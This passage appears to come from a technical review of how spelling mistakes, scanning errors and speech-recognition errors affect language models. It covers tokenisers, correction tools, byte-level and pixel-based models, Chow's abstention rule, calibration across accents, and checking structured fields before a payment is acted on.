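Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the tokeniser, which splits a misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces. The model then gives those pieces too much weight when it combines information from different parts of the prompt. But simulated scanning errors split words into more pieces than swapped letters did, and they barely reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pieces from scanning errors are more familiar to the model. In mathematics, the explanation may be simpler,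 because confusing 0 with the letter O leaves a number readable, whereas swapping digits changes it.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages with errors that imitate how people type on each language's keyboard. They deliberately left numbers unchanged. People judged an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences with these errors to be natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 with random errors. The models also performed better on the natural errors, possibly because their training text contained similar ones.

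The Qwen models' accuracy in mathematics fell from about 40% to about 27% with seven errors for every ten words. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 16.3% with swapped characters in three words out of ten. The languages, models and questions differ, but the first test left the numbers in its questions intact, which probably explains much of the gap. Larger models lost less in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' tests. The smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and the largest lost 3.7%.

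Models recover misspelt words without special training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that even small models trained only on clean sequences learned to do it. Early layers start the repair at the damaged words, and later layers collect the results at other positions, ending with the position that produces the answer. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given correctly spelt text split into single characters also rebuilt many of the usual word tokens internally, which helps explain why Zheng and colleagues saw such modest losses.

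Reasoning can help when the rest of the message contains enough information to replace what the error destroyed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model answered a misspelt Korean question wrongly but got it right when it worked step by step. In one, the model identified a malformed word for "screw" and inferred from the rest of the question that it was about a micrometer, a measuring instrument. These are selected successes, so they do not contradict the GPT-5.4 result.

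### Why automatic correction often fails

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the text before the model receives it. An ordinary spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on reading questions with neighbouring-key errors, but made results worse when letters were swapped, because it often chose a real word that was the wrong one. When Llama-3.1-8B corrected the text itself, accuracy on the reading questions fell from 73% to 13%. The model had rewritten parts of the passage that the question depended on. A much larger model, used only for the corrections, helped in one of four conditions and made no difference in the others.

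They also built a corrector that looks for rare, surprising or oddly split words and replaces them with similar words from a vocabulary. It restored the original word 67 to 70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22 to 25%. Across eight combinations of model and test, it never significantly improved accuracy, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fluent but incorrect replacement hides an error that the misspelt word would have revealed. An application that corrects text should therefore pass both the original and the corrected version to the model.

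### Models without a tokeniser

If typing errors cause harm by changing the tokens, a model without a tokeniser should be less affected. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this idea through two models from 2022, CANINE and ByT5. CANINE takes in Unicode characters, and ByT5 takes in bytes. The ByT5 paper found that such models were more robust to noise and spelling variation. The drawback is that their input sequences are longer. A ten-letter English word takes ten steps to process, while a tokeniser might turn it into one or two tokens.

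The Byte Latent Transformer, from 2024, shortens the sequence by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. *KazByte* (2026) describes how it sets the boundaries. A small model estimates the probability p of each possible next byte and calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log p.

A new patch begins wherever H, the entropy of the next byte, exceeds a threshold. If the next byte is "e" with probability 0.9 and "a" otherwise, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If eight bytes are equally likely, it is 3 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, only the second case starts a new patch. Predictable word endings join long patches, so the large main model runs fewer times. A typing error makes the following bytes harder to predict, so a misspelt word should be split into more patches and receive more computation.

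The Byte Latent Transformer still generates text one byte at a time, which is slow. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) describes a version that generates blocks of bytes together. Larger blocks make generation considerably more efficient but can reduce the quality of the text.

H-Net, a more recent design, learns its own boundaries. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes how to convert a model trained on tokens into an H-Net. The version made from Llama-3.2 3B was more accurate than the original on several kinds of noisy text, so developers may gain some robustness without training a new model from scratch. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) changes how H-Net chooses its boundaries. Across five kinds of noise, this raised average accuracy from 30.5% to 30.7% for a model with 680 million parameters, and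 from 30.8% to 31.6% for one with 1.3 billion. Both designs did much better than a token-based model, but their scores are low and the new design improves only slightly on H-Net.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that byte-level models consistently outperformed token-based models as the byte-level models grew larger, given some changes to the training and the input layer. Byte-level models had previously seemed to give up quality for robustness. The byte-level models also formed their own segments, collecting the information about each stretch of text at certain positions. In effect, they had learned a tokeniser, and its boundaries are likely to be harder to audit than a published vocabulary.

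PIXEL, a 2023 model, turns text into an image and cuts the image into patches. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared it with BERT, a token-based model trained on similar English text. At a 40% rate of typing errors, BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews and 23.7% at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2% on the same tasks. The errors made BERT's input about 30% longer but hardly changed the length of PIXEL's.

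PIXEL was less accurate on clean English, however, scoring 65.7% on one test of inference compared with BERT's 76.8%. It was also hard to train. Nine in ten runs succeeded at one learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, but none did when Tang, Xia and colleagues raised it by a quarter. PIXEL and BERT are both small models for classifying text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a chatbot built this way would perform.

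Having a model read rendered text could also improve security. The tag characters that hid instructions from human readers should not appear in the image, so the model would not receive them either. Developers would have to deal with fonts and resizing instead. But no front end can recover the intended amount when a customer types 40 instead of 50.

### Accents, unfamiliar speech and corrected transcripts

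Speech recognisers are most accurate on the kind of speech that dominates their training data. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.5% on English audiobooks and 31.8% on 4,694 recordings of real Malaysian speech, in which one sentence may mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. Accent and language mixing may not explain the whole difference, because audiobook readers also speak clearly and from a script. With background noise added to genuine speech, the rate was 34.5%.

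An average over languages can hide large differences between them. Zolkepli measured character error rates in 58 languages. The rate was 7.5% in the typical language, but the mean was 30.5% because the model fails badly in some languages. Further training may not help the speakers it is meant for. Two versions of Whisper that another group had trained further on Malay speech had word error rates of 42.3% and 60.7% on the Malaysian recordings, worse than the original Whisper.

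Developers also train smaller recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, after removing those that seem poor. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the evidence of Whisper's failures without preventing the new model from repeating them. It may also remove many recordings of the speakers whom Whisper transcribes least accurately. The new model would then learn even less about how those people sound, and its likelihoods would fit their speech even less well.

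A language model can also correct the finished transcript. It works from the words without the sound, so it relies heavily on which sentences are common. Suppose the bank's recogniser transcribes each command correctly 85% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for the other. Of 900 customers who say "pay", 135 are transcribed as saying "delay". Of 100 who say "delay", 85 are transcribed correctly. Most "delay" transcripts are therefore wrong, and a corrector that uses these frequencies will always change them to "pay". Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but customers can no longer delay a bill by voice, because the corrector also changes the 85 transcripts that were right.

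Tests of a corrector should therefore count the correct words it changes as well as the errors it fixes, with separate counts for rare requests and for different groups of speakers. Zhu and colleagues' false repairs show that correctors do change correct words in typed text, although the rate for transcripts may differ. Correction may also be unnecessary when a capable language model receives the transcript. When Zhu and colleagues replaced some words with others that sound alike, as a recogniser might, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on 100 mathematics questions fell only from 95% to 93 or 94%. Giving the language model several possible transcripts with their probabilities would be safer than giving it one corrected sentence.

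### When to ask instead of acting

The assistant that is 75% sure the customer said "pay" does not have to choose between the two commands. It can abstain and ask her. Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed in the 1950s, says when it should. If p is the probability that the best interpretation is correct, acting on it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong action. The system should act only if this is less than the cost of asking, or equivalently if

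p > 1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of a wrong action).

Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 10 and asking carries a loss of 1. If the chance of being wrong is 0.25, acting has an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong action carries a loss of only 2, the expected loss is 0.5 and the assistant should act. The assistant must be 90% confident to act in the first case and 50% confident in the second. For a mistake with a loss of 1,000, it would have to be 99.9% confident.

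Opposite mistakes can also be unequally harmful, which Harang mentions as a difficulty in detecting network attacks. If wrongly paying has a loss of 10 and wrongly delaying has a loss of 3, then the expected loss is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for delaying and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for paying. Delaying is therefore slightly better, although the customer is three times as likely to have said "pay". Asking still has a lower expected loss than either.

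How the assistant asks also matters. If the customer repeats her command and it sounds the same as before, the odds in favour of "pay" fall from 3:1 to 1:1. This calculation treats the recordings as independent evidence, which they are not if her accent or a faulty microphone made both unclear. Two buttons on a screen would settle the matter because she could answer without speaking.

The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the commands rated at 75% are correct. Confidence that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular users. For the customer with the unusual accent, the assistant reported 75% for "pay" when the true figure was 23%. If a wrong action has a loss of 2, the assistant calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and pays. The true expected loss is about 1.5, so it should have asked. Developers need to check calibration separately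 for different accents, languages and kinds of request, as they do accuracy.

The recognisers discussed so far do not supply such estimates reliably. Whisper's two scores often fail to flag text that it produces when the audio is silent. A language model's token probabilities describe how likely each word of its answer is, and they can be high for a fluent answer to a question the sender did not ask.

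Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier on the state of a model's first block of layers after the model received a damaged prompt. Given one prompt that the model would get wrong and one that it would get right, the classifier ranked them correctly 78% of the time on average. This is promising because it could provide a warning before the model writes anything. But the method requires access to the model's internal state, and ranking prompts well doesn't mean the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities.

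The way the tokeniser splits a word can also signal a misspelling, and checking it takes less computation. Zhu and colleagues used this signal alone to find misspelt words, with an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.75 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged words that were misspelt with the share of misspelt words that were flagged. Their detector worked much better than their corrector, which is a good reason to ask the user about a doubtful word instead of silently replacing it. Neither method can find a mistyped number, because the result is still a valid number. Abstention also won't stop an attacker who looks for inputs that the system misreads with high confidence.

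### Free text for requests, fixed formats for actions

A chatbot that insisted on correct spelling would reject many ordinary messages. If people mistype one word in fifty, about 64% of fifty-word messages contain at least one error. Rejecting them would be hardest on people with dyslexia and those writing in a second language. A stricter recogniser would also still have to interpret the messages it accepted, because even perfectly spelt sentences can mean more than one thing.

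The case for strictness rests on the consequences of misreading input. In her keynote at the 2021 LangSec workshop, Kathleen Fisher cited an estimate by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that 80% of the issues in a public database of software vulnerabilities involve failures to validate input. She wanted developers to specify the input language formally and test that specification, but nobody can do this for ordinary conversation.

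A small error in an instruction can also make a system do the opposite of what was asked. *Textraction* (2026) presents a system that keeps or removes sounds in a recording according to a written request. With one typing error in every instruction word, such as "keep" or "remove", 12.9% of the extracted recordings contained the opposite sound from the one requested. With an error in every word that described the sounds, 36.0% did. These tests are severe, since few people misspell every such word, but the system returned the wrong sounds without indicating a problem. A switch for "keep" and "remove" would prevent the first kind of failure and take the user almost no effort.

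The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply to different stages of the same request. The customer should be able to ask for a payment however she likes. The assistant can turn her request into an order with separate fields for the recipient, the amount and the date, and ordinary software can check each field against a strict format. Under Chow's rule, the order then needs her confirmation if it sends money to a new recipient, but not if it only shows her a balance.

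A strict format catches an error only if the result is invalid, so its designers should make sure that most errors produce an invalid result. Bank card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a mistake in any single digit makes the number invalid. The bank can then ask for the number again without having to guess what the customer meant. A payment amount has no check digit, so if the customer types 40 instead of 50, the format won't catch the mistake, and the customer has to check the amount before the money leaves the account.
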